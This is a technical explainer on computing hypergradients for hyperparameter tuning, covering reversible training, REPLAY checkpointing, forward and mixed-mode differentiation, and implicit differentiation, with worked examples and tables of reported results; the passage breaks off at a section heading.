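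The result, 1111, is close to the true product of 1110.6. To reverse the multiplication, the program follows the same steps with 9 and 10 swapped. Dividing 1111 by 9 gives 123, which becomes the velocity, and a remainder of 4, which goes into the buffer. Multiplying 123 by 10 gives 1230, and adding the 4 back gives 1234 and empties the buffer.

The saving comes from the fifth operation. After the multiplication by 9, the velocity is a multiple of 9, so the program can add any number from 0 to 8 to it and later recover that number as a remainder. The velocity can therefore hold most of the information that would otherwise go in the buffer. If the buffer starts empty, the ten velocities from 1230 to 1239 map to the nine values from 1107 to 1115. The first nine each get their own value. The tenth, 1239, shares 1107 with 1230, but leaves a 1 in the buffer to distinguish it.

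Starting from 1234, the first five multiplications give 1111, 1000, 900, 810 and 729, and each leaves the buffer empty. The sixth gives 648 and leaves a 1 in the buffer.

The rest of the training step is easier to reverse. The program stores weights and velocities as 64-bit whole numbers with an implied decimal point, so it can undo an addition exactly by subtracting the same number. To reproduce that number, the gradient calculation must return the same bits whenever it gets the same input. Some GPU libraries do not guarantee this, and St. Jules lists one of them, cuDNN, as a possible source of randomness in his experiments.

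### What the buffer costs

Each multiplication makes the buffer $d$ times larger and then divides it by $n$. On average it grows by a factor of $d/n = 1/\gamma$, so its length grows by

$$\log_2 d - \log_2 n = \log_2 \frac{1}{\gamma} \text{ bits}$$

per weight and step. Without the trick of hiding information in the velocity, the cost would be $\log_2 d$ bits, or 3.3 instead of 0.15 for the ratio 9/10.

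| $\gamma$ | Bits per weight and step | Saving compared with storing 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 211-fold |
| 0.98 | 0.029 | 1,098-fold |

No scheme for reversing these steps exactly can store fewer bits on average. A training step first multiplies every velocity by $\gamma$. It then shifts the velocities by an amount that depends only on the weights, and the weights by an amount that depends only on the velocities. The shifts leave volumes unchanged, so for a network with $k$ weights the step shrinks any region of possible states by a factor of $\gamma^k$. The states a computer can represent in this format are evenly spaced, so on average $\gamma^{-k}$ old states lead to each new one. Telling them apart takes $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ bits per weight.

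The buffer reduces memory use by a large but constant factor, so it still grows with every step. In the slides for their talk *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization with Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams consider a network with $10^7$ weights trained for $10^5$ steps. At 32 bits per number, its trajectory takes four terabytes to store, while the buffer for a momentum of 0.9 takes 19 gigabytes. With the same momentum, a run of 10,000 steps needs 1,520 bits of buffer per weight, equivalent to about 48 copies of the weights.

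### Tuning learning rates and initial weights

Maclaurin and colleagues wrote their own automatic differentiation package for these experiments, Autograd, which handles loops, branches and gradients of gradients in ordinary Python code. They first tuned a learning-rate schedule for a small network with four layers of weights, trained for 100 steps on 10,000 MNIST images. At every step, each layer had one learning rate for its weights and another for its biases (the constants added in each layer), which makes 800 hyperparameters. They typically ran 50 outer steps, using Adam with a step size of 0.04. Each outer step used new random initial weights and new batches, so that the schedule would not be fitted to a single run.

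The tuned schedule began with large steps only in the top layer, then took larger steps in the first layer, and finally took smaller steps in all layers over the last ten training steps. The schedules for the biases and the momentum showed less of a pattern. The hypergradient, averaged over 100 random seeds, also varied smoothly from one training step to the next, which suggests that it contained more than noise.

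Tuning lowered the final training loss, but the experiment does not show how good the schedule was. For comparison, Bayesian optimisation chose a single fixed learning rate of 2.4 for the whole network, but the paper does not report the loss at that rate. It also does not compare the tuned schedule with a conventional one that starts high and decays. The slowdown at the end may also be specific to runs of 100 steps, because the schedule has one entry per step and cannot be applied directly to a longer run.

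A second experiment tuned eight hyperparameters, which set the scale of the random initial weights and biases in each layer. A common rule sets the scale of the weights to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of inputs to each unit. For the first layer, which has 784 pixels as inputs, the rule gives 0.036, and the tuned scale came out close to that. This is a reassuring check on the gradient, since nothing in the procedure favoured the rule. However, eight hyperparameters are few enough that gradient-free search could also have tuned them.

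### Tuning thousands of penalties and pixels

Two other experiments had far too many hyperparameters for gradient-free search. In the first, Maclaurin and colleagues used logistic regression, a classifier with one weight for each pair of input pixel and output digit, and gave each of the 7,840 weights its own penalty. They chose such a simple model because the tuned penalties can be drawn as ten images, one per digit, showing which pixels the classifier should rely on less.

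In the second, the hyperparameters were the training data. The training set was ten images, one labelled with each digit from 0 to 9. All ten started blank, and gradient descent adjusted their pixels to improve the trained model's performance on 10,000 held-out MNIST images. The ten images again gave 7,840 hyperparameters, a little below the limit of one per held-out example suggested by the paper's rule of thumb. Some of the resulting pixels had negative values, which no real image has. Later researchers developed this idea under the name dataset distillation.

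The paper shows pictures of the tuned values for both experiments but gives no test accuracy. The experiments show that gradient descent can adjust thousands of hyperparameters at once and produce structured results, but not that the tuned models were better than models with a single well-chosen penalty or models trained on a few real images.

The initial weights are the last input to training that one could tune this way. If the learning rates are all zero, training leaves these weights unchanged, so the outer steps amount to ordinary training on the held-out set. The paper omits this experiment, citing "philosophical vertigo".

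### Sharing weights between alphabets

The experiment with ten alphabets is the only one in the paper that compares results numerically on test data. It used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with just 15 examples of each. With so little data, sharing information between the networks for different alphabets should improve results, but too much sharing makes the networks treat different alphabets as if they were alike.

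The penalty on the weights had the form $w^\top A w$, where $A$ contains a number for every pair of weights. Such a matrix would be far too large to tune, so Maclaurin and colleagues built it from three ten-by-ten tables, one for each layer, with an entry for each pair of alphabets. Maclaurin and colleagues list the results in their slides:

| Arrangement | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
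| Separate networks | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| Shared lowest layer | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Tuned sharing | 0.60 | 1.13 |

These must be average losses, since several are above 1. Tuned sharing reduced the test loss by 16 per cent compared with separate networks, and by 10 per cent compared with the arrangement a person might have chosen by hand. It also avoided the increase in training loss that came with the fully shared layer. However, the table does not report the variation between runs, and inner training lasted only 50 steps.

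All these experiments used small models and short runs. According to the paper's conclusion, the method can differentiate through "hundreds of training iterations". The researchers also warn that the hypergradient becomes uninformative when the learning rate is too high, so they started with low rates and stopped tuning when the hypergradient began to grow.

### Why later work gave up exact reversal

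In their slides, Maclaurin and colleagues describe the method as only twice as slow as ordinary training. Fu, Luo and colleagues (2016) found it much slower in practice. In *DrMAD*, they ran the original code on a similar MNIST network to tune 934 penalties, with 2,000 inner steps and 30 outer steps. This took 717 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds per inner step for a tiny network. They also estimated that a run of 200,000 steps with 0.1 gigabytes of weights would need at least 100 gigabytes of memory, even with the buffer.

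Their alternative does not retrace the real path at all. It keeps only the initial and final weights and assumes that training moved between them in a straight line at constant speed:

$$w_t \approx \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right) w_0 + \frac{t}{T}\, w_T.$$

The backward pass then uses these made-up states. On the same task, this method took 16 minutes and used a hundredth of the memory, and its test error was close to that of exact reversal. On the Omniglot task, it matched the exact method's test loss of 1.13.

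The two methods can produce similar test results even when their gradients differ. St. Jules compared the gradients directly on a small MNIST network. With 2,000 reverse steps, the approximate hypergradient was several orders of magnitude too large. With about 200, it was roughly the right size, but in longer runs it sometimes pointed more than 90 degrees away from the exact one. The test error kept falling anyway, possibly because these networks started with poor penalties that were easy to improve. When he applied the approximation to a larger image classifier whose penalties were already sensible, the test error was lowest before the first outer step. He had forgotten to fix the randomness in one part of that training procedure, so the failure may not be entirely due to the straight-line approximation.

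The buffer is also poorly suited to modern hardware. The original code gives every velocity a whole number that can grow without limit, but graphics processors work efficiently only when all the numbers have the same fixed size. In *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks*, MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2018) used the buffer to save memory in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. That update multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 1, much as momentum does with the velocity. To avoid unlimited numbers, they replaced each one with a list of 64-bit whole numbers, but whenever one list in a batch was full, every list had to grow.

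With these changes, the buffer was about twice the theoretical minimum size, and each backward pass took two to three times as much computation as usual. When each number in the state lost no more than two or three bits per word, the networks needed 10 to 15 times less memory than ordinary ones on a small language-modelling dataset and were about as accurate.

MacKay and colleagues also found a problem that the 2015 paper does not discuss. The information that the procedure stores in the value acts as noise. With the ratio 9/10, it adds at most 8 units in the last place, which is negligible for a 64-bit number. A more finely specified ratio, such as 8,999/10,000, can add almost 9,000 units. In their networks, which had fewer digits to spare, performance dropped sharply until they limited the multiplier to 10 bits of precision and gave the state 23. The same trade-off arises when tuning the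 momentum coefficient, since small changes to it require ratios with large numerators.

Another obstacle is that the reversal has to be worked out separately for each optimiser. Maclaurin and colleagues expected it to extend to Adam, and the algebra allows this. Adam's two running averages determine each move, so a program can undo the last move, recompute the gradient and then recover the previous averages. With the usual coefficients of 0.9 and 0.999, the two multiplications would lose 0.153 bits per weight per step, barely more than momentum alone. But someone would have to implement all of this in exact arithmetic, and even the original code needs an old revision of Autograd to run, according to the notes Maclaurin and colleagues published with it.

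Using the formulas for a simpler optimiser instead is risky. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) tests a related calculation, which goes back through training to estimate how much each example influenced the finished model. For models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, formulas for AdamW were more accurate than formulas for plain gradient descent in all four settings, by 10 to over 300 per cent. The AdamW formulas used saved gradients and running averages rather than reconstructing them.

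Reverse mode does not require training to be reversible. Franceschi and colleagues derived it in 2017 for any differentiable optimiser, but their method stores the whole trajectory. Engstrom and colleagues rejected reversal in 2025 because it does not work for plain gradient descent and has problems with numerical precision. They save a small number of states during training and use these to recompute the others when the backward pass needs them.

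## Fitting the calculation into memory

Reverse mode needs a lot of memory because it stores the training states and the intermediate results inside each step, such as the outputs of every layer. Several methods besides reversible training store less and still compute the hypergradient exactly, up to rounding error.

The simplest method is to differentiate one inner step at a time. The program saves only the states. When the backward pass reaches step $t$, the program loads $s_t$, reruns that step with automatic differentiation, and discards the intermediate results before moving to $s_{t-1}$. It can store the states on disk, but they are large. With Adam, each state contains three numbers per weight (the weight itself and two running averages). At four bytes per number, each state of a model with 100 million weights takes 1.2 gigabytes, and a run of 1,024 steps produces 1.2 terabytes of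 them.

### Checkpointing and REPLAY

A program can avoid storing most of the states by recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. It saves an occasional state, called a checkpoint, and repeats the training steps from there to recover the states in between. Saving every 32nd state of a 1,024-step run gives 32 checkpoints. The backward pass goes through the 32 segments from last to first, rerunning each one to fill in its states. The program never stores more than about 64 states at once, and the reruns add up to about one extra training run.

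REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea recursively:

1. Train the model once, with all randomness fixed, and compute the gradient of the outer objective at the final weights.
2. Split the run into $k$ equal segments and save the state at the start of each.
3. Split the last segment into $k$ shorter ones in the same way, and continue until the segments are one step long.
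4. Take the backward pass through the states just recovered, delete them, and go back to the nearest earlier segment that still needs splitting.

With eight training steps and $k = 2$, the backward pass starts after the first training run and needs the states in reverse order, from 7 down to 0.

| Rerun | Steps | States in storage | States used next |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 4 | 4 | 0, 4 | |
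| From 4 to 6 | 2 | 0, 4, 6 | |
| From 6 to 7 | 1 | 0, 4, 6, 7 | 7, 6 |
| From 4 to 5 | 1 | 0, 4, 5 | 5, 4 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0, 2 | |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The reruns take 12 steps in addition to the original eight, and the program never stores more than four states.

In general, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and needs $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, where $\log_k T$ is the number of times the run can be split before only single steps are left. These formulas from the paper are slightly pessimistic. Finding the starts of $k$ segments doesn't require running the last segment, and the start of the first one is already in storage. Counting exactly gives $1 + (k-1)\log_k T$ states and $1 + \frac{k-1}{k}\log_k T$ runs. For $T = 1{,}024$:

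| $k$ | States (formula) | Runs (formula) | States (exact count) | Runs (exact count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 64 | 3 | 63 | 2.9 |

For the model with 100 million weights, $k = 32$ reduces storage from 1.2 terabytes to 77 gigabytes. Reducing $k$ to 2 saves more space but roughly doubles the number of runs, so it makes sense to choose the largest $k$ that fits in memory.

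The table counts only the work of producing the states, not the backward pass through training. That pass has to differentiate each step's gradient calculation, which is itself a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

Recursive checkpointing is much older than REPLAY. Andreas Griewank showed in 1992 that it lets storage grow with only the logarithm of the number of steps. Engstrom and colleagues believe they were the first to use this version for hypergradients of training. Others have since adopted REPLAY. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's trained policy.

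### Making training repeatable

REPLAY works with any differentiable optimiser, but every rerun has to reproduce the original states. The order of the examples, any random changes to the images and all other randomness therefore have to be the same each time. A mismatch may not cause an error, because the backward pass can still combine derivatives from slightly different runs. A simple check is to rerun one segment and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint.

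A checkpoint therefore needs to include more than the weights. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) were training a language model with 152 million weights when their computing platform's time limit stopped the run at step 88,788 of 91,553. They resumed it from the saved weights, the optimiser's state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. Loading the checkpoint was quick, but their software rebuilt the whole dataset at every launch, so they spent 2.35 hours on preparation for 0.7 hours of training. REPLAY restarts training many times, so its data loader has to be able to jump straight to any batch.

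The backward pass also rules out some common ways to speed up training. In 2025, the REPLAY implementation needed 32-bit arithmetic, while large models usually train mostly in 16-bit. It also couldn't use FlashAttention, a fast GPU routine for the attention layers of language models, because nobody had written a version that could be differentiated twice. Lee and colleagues still used full 32-bit precision in 2026.

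### The largest runs so far

Engstrom and colleagues say REPLAY can handle billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. Their experiments reached each of these scales, but not both at once.

| Source | Model | Inner steps differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-9 image classifier | Whole run, about 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | CLIP, which matches images to captions | Last 325 of 3,125 |
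| Engstrom and colleagues | Gemma-2B language model, training only small added matrices | Last 150 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86 million weights | Whole run, 30,518 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 152 million weights | Stretches of 100 |

(For ResNet-9, the main text gives 12 passes over the data and the appendix 18, which would be 1,920 or 2,880 steps.)

The backward pass in the CLIP and Gemma calculations could stop early because the hyperparameters, weights on the training examples, entered training at only one late step. No earlier state depends on them, so going back further would not change the result. The result is the exact effect of slightly increasing an example's weight at that step, which Engstrom and colleagues use to estimate the effect of including the example throughout training.

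CLIP also had a memory problem within each training step. Its loss compares every image with every caption in a batch of 4,096, so the batch cannot be split into independent pieces. The researchers placed extra checkpoints just before the part of the network that processes the images and captions, which let them run that part on a few examples at a time.

Checkpointing can make a long calculation fit in memory, but the hypergradient may still be useless. In the longest run in the table, the derivative grew too large for 32-bit numbers. Lee and colleagues were using *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a method built on REPLAY that predicts the effect of removing particular training examples. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step as the backward pass went through the run's 30,518 steps. That compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, but the largest 32-bit number is about $3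 \times 10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7 per cent of the scores for blocks of training text were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative made the scores finite, but they still barely predicted the results of retraining. The method worked much better over stretches of 100 steps.

### Forward mode

Forward mode needs neither checkpoints nor reruns, because it updates the derivative of the state alongside training. For momentum, the state consists of the weights $w$ and the velocity $v$. Let $W$ and $V$ be their derivatives with respect to a single learning rate $\alpha$. Differentiating the update formulas from the previous section gives

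$$V_{t+1} = \gamma V_t - (1-\gamma) H_t W_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t + v_{t+1} + \alpha V_{t+1}.$$

For the momentum coefficient $\gamma$, the first formula has an extra term, $v_t + g_t$, and the second loses the term $v_{t+1}$. Each hyperparameter takes one Hessian-vector product per step. In the two-step momentum example of the previous section, where $\alpha = \gamma = 0.5$, the derivatives develop as follows:

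| | $V$ for $\alpha$ | $W$ for $\alpha$ | $V$ for $\gamma$ | $W$ for $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the second step | 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the final values of $W$ by the derivative of the final loss, 0.4375, gives −0.4375 for the learning rate and 0.328 for momentum, the same values that running training backwards gives.

Franceschi and colleagues checked the costs of the two modes in 2017 on small networks trained for 1,000 steps on MNIST. As they added hyperparameters to a network with 199,210 weights, the time rose in proportion for forward mode but hardly changed for reverse mode. With two hyperparameters and a growing number of weights, memory use rose in proportion for reverse mode but stayed flat for forward mode. (It must eventually rise there too, since forward mode stores derivatives for every weight.)

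Handling $m$ hyperparameters in a single forward-mode run takes $m$ additional copies of the state, however long the run is. With 20 hyperparameters, that is as many copies as REPLAY stores for 1,024 steps with $k = 2$, and forward mode has to keep them in working memory, whereas REPLAY's checkpoints can go on disk. Computing one derivative per run instead needs only one additional copy but takes $m$ runs, which can be done in parallel on different machines.

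Sharing hyperparameters between steps reduces $m$. A separate learning rate for each of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 derivatives, but one rate per 1,000 steps needs only ten. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2020) combined forward mode with sharing to differentiate through long runs. Sharing also helps when hypergradients degrade over many steps, a problem that forward mode alone does not fix.

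Updating hyperparameters only at the end of each training run can be too slow, even when there are few of them. Franceschi and colleagues tried this with three hyperparameters of a speech-recognition network with 15 million weights, but made no appreciable progress in 24 hours on one GPU. They got results only when they updated the hyperparameters during training.

The two modes can also work together. Suppose someone wants to know how each of 50,000 training images affects a classifier's loss on each of 1,000 test images. One run of REPLAY gives the effects of all the training images on one test loss, or on any weighted sum of the test losses. One forward pass gives the effect on every test loss of changing the training images' weights in one chosen combination. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, combine the two to approximate the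 full table of effects with fewer runs of REPLAY. To measure the error, they also computed the exact table for ten classifiers with 10 million weights each, running REPLAY once per test image. The approximation is much less accurate when it uses few runs. With 50 runs for 500 test images, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with the results of retraining without a random 1 per cent of the data, compared with 0.91 for the exact table.

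### Mixed-mode differentiation

Checkpointing reduces the number of stored states, but differentiating a single training step of a large model can still take too much memory. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with MixFlow-MG, a Google DeepMind method that changes the order of the calculation inside each step.

An ordinary training step computes a gradient in reverse mode. Differentiating the whole run in reverse mode means going backwards through that calculation too, which requires storing the intermediate results of both the model's forward pass and its backward pass. Every open-source hypergradient package the researchers checked worked this way.

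MixFlow-MG takes advantage of the symmetry of the Hessian. At each step, the backward pass has a vector $u$, the derivative of the outcome with respect to that step's gradient, and needs the product $u^\top H$. Because $H$ is symmetric, $Hu$ contains the same numbers, and $Hu$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $u$. Forward mode can compute this rate alongside the gradient, without storing the results of the model's backward pass. The same calculation covers any hyperparameters $\theta$ in the training loss:

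$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} \Big( \nabla_w L(w + \varepsilon u, \theta), \; \nabla_\theta L(w + \varepsilon u, \theta) \Big) \Big|_{\varepsilon = 0} = \Big( Hu, \; \nabla_\theta \big(u \cdot \nabla_w L(w, \theta)\big) \Big).$$

For example, the loss $L = \theta w^2/2$, with a single weight $w$ and a penalty strength $\theta$, has derivatives $\theta w$ with respect to $w$ and $w^2/2$ with respect to $\theta$. As $w$ moves in the direction $u$, these derivatives change at the rates $\theta u$ and $wu$, the two products the backward pass needs.

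The pass from one step to the previous one is still in reverse mode, so this works with thousands of hyperparameters. It takes only a few lines of code, which the paper prints for both JAX and PyTorch. (The PyTorch listing calls an undefined function, `loss`, where it should use `inner_loss_fn`.)

Most of the savings depend on two other techniques. The first recomputes the intermediate results of each block of layers instead of storing them. The second saves the gradient from each inner step so that the backward pass doesn't have to compute it again. For a language model with 489 million weights, the peak memory use in gigabytes was:

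| Version | GPU | TPU (Google's AI chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 371 | 274 |
| Standard, recomputing blocks | 180 | 124 |
| Mixed-mode, recomputing blocks | 175 | 44 |
| Mixed-mode, recomputing blocks and saving gradients | 55 | 47 |

On the 80-gigabyte GPU, changing the order hardly helped unless the program also saved the gradients, and saving the gradients alone didn't help. On the TPU, changing the order was enough to reduce memory use, and saving the gradients made each outer step about 20 per cent faster.

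The savings grow with the number of layers. For the largest models, memory for intermediate results fell by a factor of about 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on TPUs. But the stored states take as much space as before, so total memory fell only four- to sixfold, according to the paper's appendix. The paper's conclusion reports "up to 10x total memory reductions", which seems to refer to the intermediate results alone. Across a range of smaller models and three tuning tasks, computing time fell by a median of 12 per cent, and by at most 25 per cent on GPUs and 20 per cent on TPUs.

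The models had up to 16 billion weights, but inner training lasted only two to eight steps. For the larger models, the standard version would have needed over ten times the available memory, so its figures must be the compiler's estimates rather than measurements from completed runs. In longer runs, the states would take up most of the memory. Kemaev and colleagues recommend combining their method with checkpointing or reversible training, but tested neither combination.

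### Choosing a method

Forward mode is the easiest choice for one or two hyperparameters. It can still be worth using for around ten, since it avoids checkpoints and reruns, but with that many it usually needs more compute than REPLAY. If each derivative takes about three times as long as training, ten derivatives take about as much compute as 30 training runs. For a 1,024-step run, REPLAY with $k = 32$ takes the compute of about three training runs to produce the states and roughly three more for the backward pass, however many hyperparameters there are.

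With hundreds or thousands of hyperparameters, storing all the states makes sense if they fit on disk, because it avoids the reruns. Otherwise, REPLAY is the most practical option, because reversible training needs special arithmetic and a separate derivation for each optimiser. Mixed-mode differentiation is worth adding to any reverse-mode method when a single step takes too much memory.

In the table below, $T$ is the number of inner steps, $m$ the number of hyperparameters and $\gamma$ the momentum coefficient. "Backward pass" means the pass through all $T$ steps.

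| Method | Time | Memory | Exactness | Practical demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing every state | One run and a backward pass | $T$ states, plus the intermediate results of one step | Exact up to rounding | Same batch and randomness when redoing each step; operations that can be differentiated twice |
| Reversible training | One run, a reconstruction of every step and a backward pass | $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ bits per weight and step, plus the intermediate results of one step | Recovers every state bit for bit | Momentum above zero; whole-number arithmetic; gradients that repeat bit for bit |
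| REPLAY | Up to $1 + \log_k T$ runs and a backward pass | About $k \log_k T$ states, plus the intermediate results of one step | Exact up to rounding if reruns match the original | Reproducible data order and randomness; fast restarts; operations that can be differentiated twice |
| Forward mode | One run, plus $m$ derivative calculations per step | $m$ additional copies of the state, whatever the value of $T$ | Exact up to rounding | Few hyperparameters; forward-mode support for every operation in the training step |
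| Mixed-mode, added to a reverse-mode method | Median saving of 12% in tests | 10 to 25 times less for intermediate results in the largest models; no change for states | Same as the method it is added to | Forward-mode support for the gradient calculation; a loss with continuous second derivatives |

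## Using only the end point of training: implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation computes a hypergradient from the finished model, without going back through training. When training has converged, the gradient of the training loss is zero at the final weights. It must be zero again after a small change to the hyperparameters and further training, and this condition determines how far the weights move. The calculation needs no record of earlier states, so its memory use does not depend on the length of training.

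### Deriving the formula

Let $w^*(z)$ be the weights that training converges to with hyperparameters $z$. For every $z$ close to the current values,

$$\nabla_w L(w^*(z), z) = 0.$$

The left side stays at zero as $z$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $z$ is zero too. By the chain rule, that derivative has one part from the movement of the weights and one from the direct effect of $z$ on the training gradient:

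$$H \frac{dw^*}{dz} + M = 0, \qquad \text{where} \quad H = \nabla^2_{ww} L, \quad M = \nabla^2_{wz} L.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, and $M$ is the mixed second derivative, which gives the rate at which each hyperparameter changes each entry of the training gradient. Solving for the response of the weights and multiplying by the gradient of the outer objective gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{dz} = -H^{-1} M, \qquad \nabla F(z) = -\nabla \varphi(w^*) \, H^{-1} M.$$

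This is the implicit function theorem applied to training, and the regularisation methods of the 1990s already relied on it. It requires the following:

- Training has reached a point where the gradient of the training loss is exactly zero.
- The training loss has continuous second derivatives near that point, and the outer objective is differentiable.
- The Hessian is invertible there, so no direction is flat.
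- The hyperparameters are continuous and appear in the training loss.

The training loss doesn't have to be convex, because these conditions concern only the solution that training reached.

As an example, take a single weight with the training loss $(w-2)^2/2 + \lambda w^2/2$ and the held-out loss $(w-1)^2/2$. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on the weight. Setting the training gradient, $w - 2 + \lambda w$, to zero gives $w^* = 2/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$:

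| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Trained weight $w^*$ | 1.333 |
| Hessian $H = 1 + \lambda$ | 1.5 |
| Mixed derivative $M = w^*$ | 1.333 |
| Response of the weight, $-M/H$ | −0.889 |
| Derivative of the held-out loss, $w^* - 1$ | 0.333 |
| Hypergradient | −0.296 |

The negative sign means that a stronger penalty would lower the held-out loss. An outer step of size 1 raises $\lambda$ to 0.796, and retraining with this value lowers the held-out loss from 0.056 to 0.006. The optimum is $\lambda = 1$, where the trained weight is 1.

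### Avoiding the inverse

Inverting the Hessian of a network with a million weights would take about $10^{18}$ operations. Fortunately, the formula needs only the vector $q$ that solves

$$H q = \nabla \varphi(w^*)^\top.$$

The hypergradient is then $-q^\top M$, and a program computes $q^\top M$ by differentiating the scalar $q \cdot \nabla_w L$ with respect to $z$. Solving one such system is enough for any number of hyperparameters.

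The conjugate gradient method solves the system by successive approximation, using one Hessian-vector product per iteration. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the method's speed depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures of the training loss. It is therefore slow when the loss is much flatter in some directions than in others.

Pedregosa (2016), in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*, solved the linear system with conjugate gradients and showed that early outer steps need only rough solutions. At outer step $k$, his algorithm trains until the weights are within $\varepsilon_k$ of the solution, then solves the linear system to the same tolerance. The error in the hypergradient is at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon_k$. If the tolerances add up to a finite number, as they do for $\varepsilon_k = 1/k^2$ but not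 for $1/k$, the hyperparameters converge to a point where no small permitted change improves the outer objective to first order. The proof uses an outer step size that depends on an unknown constant, so his experiments used an adaptive step size without a guarantee. *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) derives a similar error bound for convex training losses with kinks.

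Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, used the Neumann series instead. It is the matrix version of the geometric series $1/(1-x) = 1 + x + x^2 + \dots$:

$$H^{-1} = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^j.$$

The series converges if every curvature is positive and $\alpha$ is less than 2 divided by the largest one. To use the first $K$ terms, a program sets $v$ and $p$ to $\nabla \varphi$, repeats the updates $v \leftarrow v - \alpha H v$ and $p \leftarrow p + v$ a total of $K - 1$ times, and returns $\alpha p$. (The paper's formula for the truncated series omits the factor $\alpha$ at the front. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this makes the hypergradient 100 times too large, although its direction is still right.) In the example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimates quickly approach the exact value:

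| Terms | Estimate of $1/H$ | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.222 |
| 2 | 0.625 | −0.278 |
| 3 | 0.656 | −0.292 |
| 4 | 0.664 | −0.295 |
| All | 0.667 | −0.296 |

The truncated series has a simple interpretation. Suppose gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ starts at the solution and runs for $K$ steps. The gradient is zero, so the weights don't move, and every step has the same derivatives, $A = I - \alpha H$ and $B = -\alpha M$. Backpropagating through those steps gives

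$$\frac{dw_K}{dz} = -\alpha \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (I - \alpha H)^j M,$$

which is exactly the response that the first $K$ terms produce. But because all the states are identical, the program stores only one. Keeping a single term amounts to differentiating through one training step, as DARTS does.

Truncation mostly affects the flat directions. In a direction with curvature $h$, the first $K$ terms recover a fraction $1 - (1 - \alpha h)^K$ of the true inverse. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 terms, this is 88 per cent for $h = 1$ but only 2 per cent for $h = 0.01$. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that truncation is similar to adding $1/(\alpha K)$ to every curvature before inverting. The truncated series therefore mostly omits changes that require the weights to move far along a flat direction.

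### Tuning millions of hyperparameters

Lorraine and colleagues alternated between several training steps and one hyperparameter update, without restarting training. They first tested whether their method could overfit the validation set. Using only 50 CIFAR-10 examples for training and validation, they gave each weight of AlexNet, an image classifier, its own penalty, for a total of more than 50 million hyperparameters. Tuning these penalties raised accuracy to 100 per cent on the validation images, but accuracy on the test set was much lower. The experiment shows that the hypergradients can steer the model very effectively.

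In a more useful application, the hyperparameters were the 6,659 weights of a small network that altered training images before a classifier trained on them. Without tuning, this network left the images unchanged.

| Approximation of the inverse Hessian | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 92.6% |
| Identity matrix | 94.1% |
| Three Neumann terms | 94.6% |
| Backpropagation through three steps | 94.7% |

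Most of the gain came from the crudest approximation. Conjugate gradients was unstable here and did no better than the identity matrix, even though on a small regression problem it had always come closer to the exact hypergradient in Euclidean distance. (The Neumann series often had the more accurate direction.)

The largest comparison with other tuning methods used a language model with about 13 million weights, trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The hyperparameters controlled several forms of regularisation, mainly dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

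| Method | Hyperparameters | Test perplexity | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 7 | 81.46 | 100,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 7 | 69.29 | 100,000 |
| Self-tuning network, which learns to predict the effect of hyperparameters | 7 | 67.68 | 25,000 |
| New starting values, no tuning | 0 | 71.91 | 18,500 |
| Implicit differentiation | 7 | 66.40 | 18,500 |
| Implicit differentiation | 1,691,951 | 66.14 | 18,500 |

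The new starting values alone did much better than random search, so the comparison with the older methods exaggerates the benefit of hypergradients. Tuning seven hyperparameters from those values lowered perplexity by 5.5, and tuning 1.7 million more lowered it by only another 0.26. The identical times can't exactly reflect the computation required, since computing hypergradients takes extra work. According to the paper's abstract, joint tuning takes a few times more resources than ordinary training.

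### When training stops early

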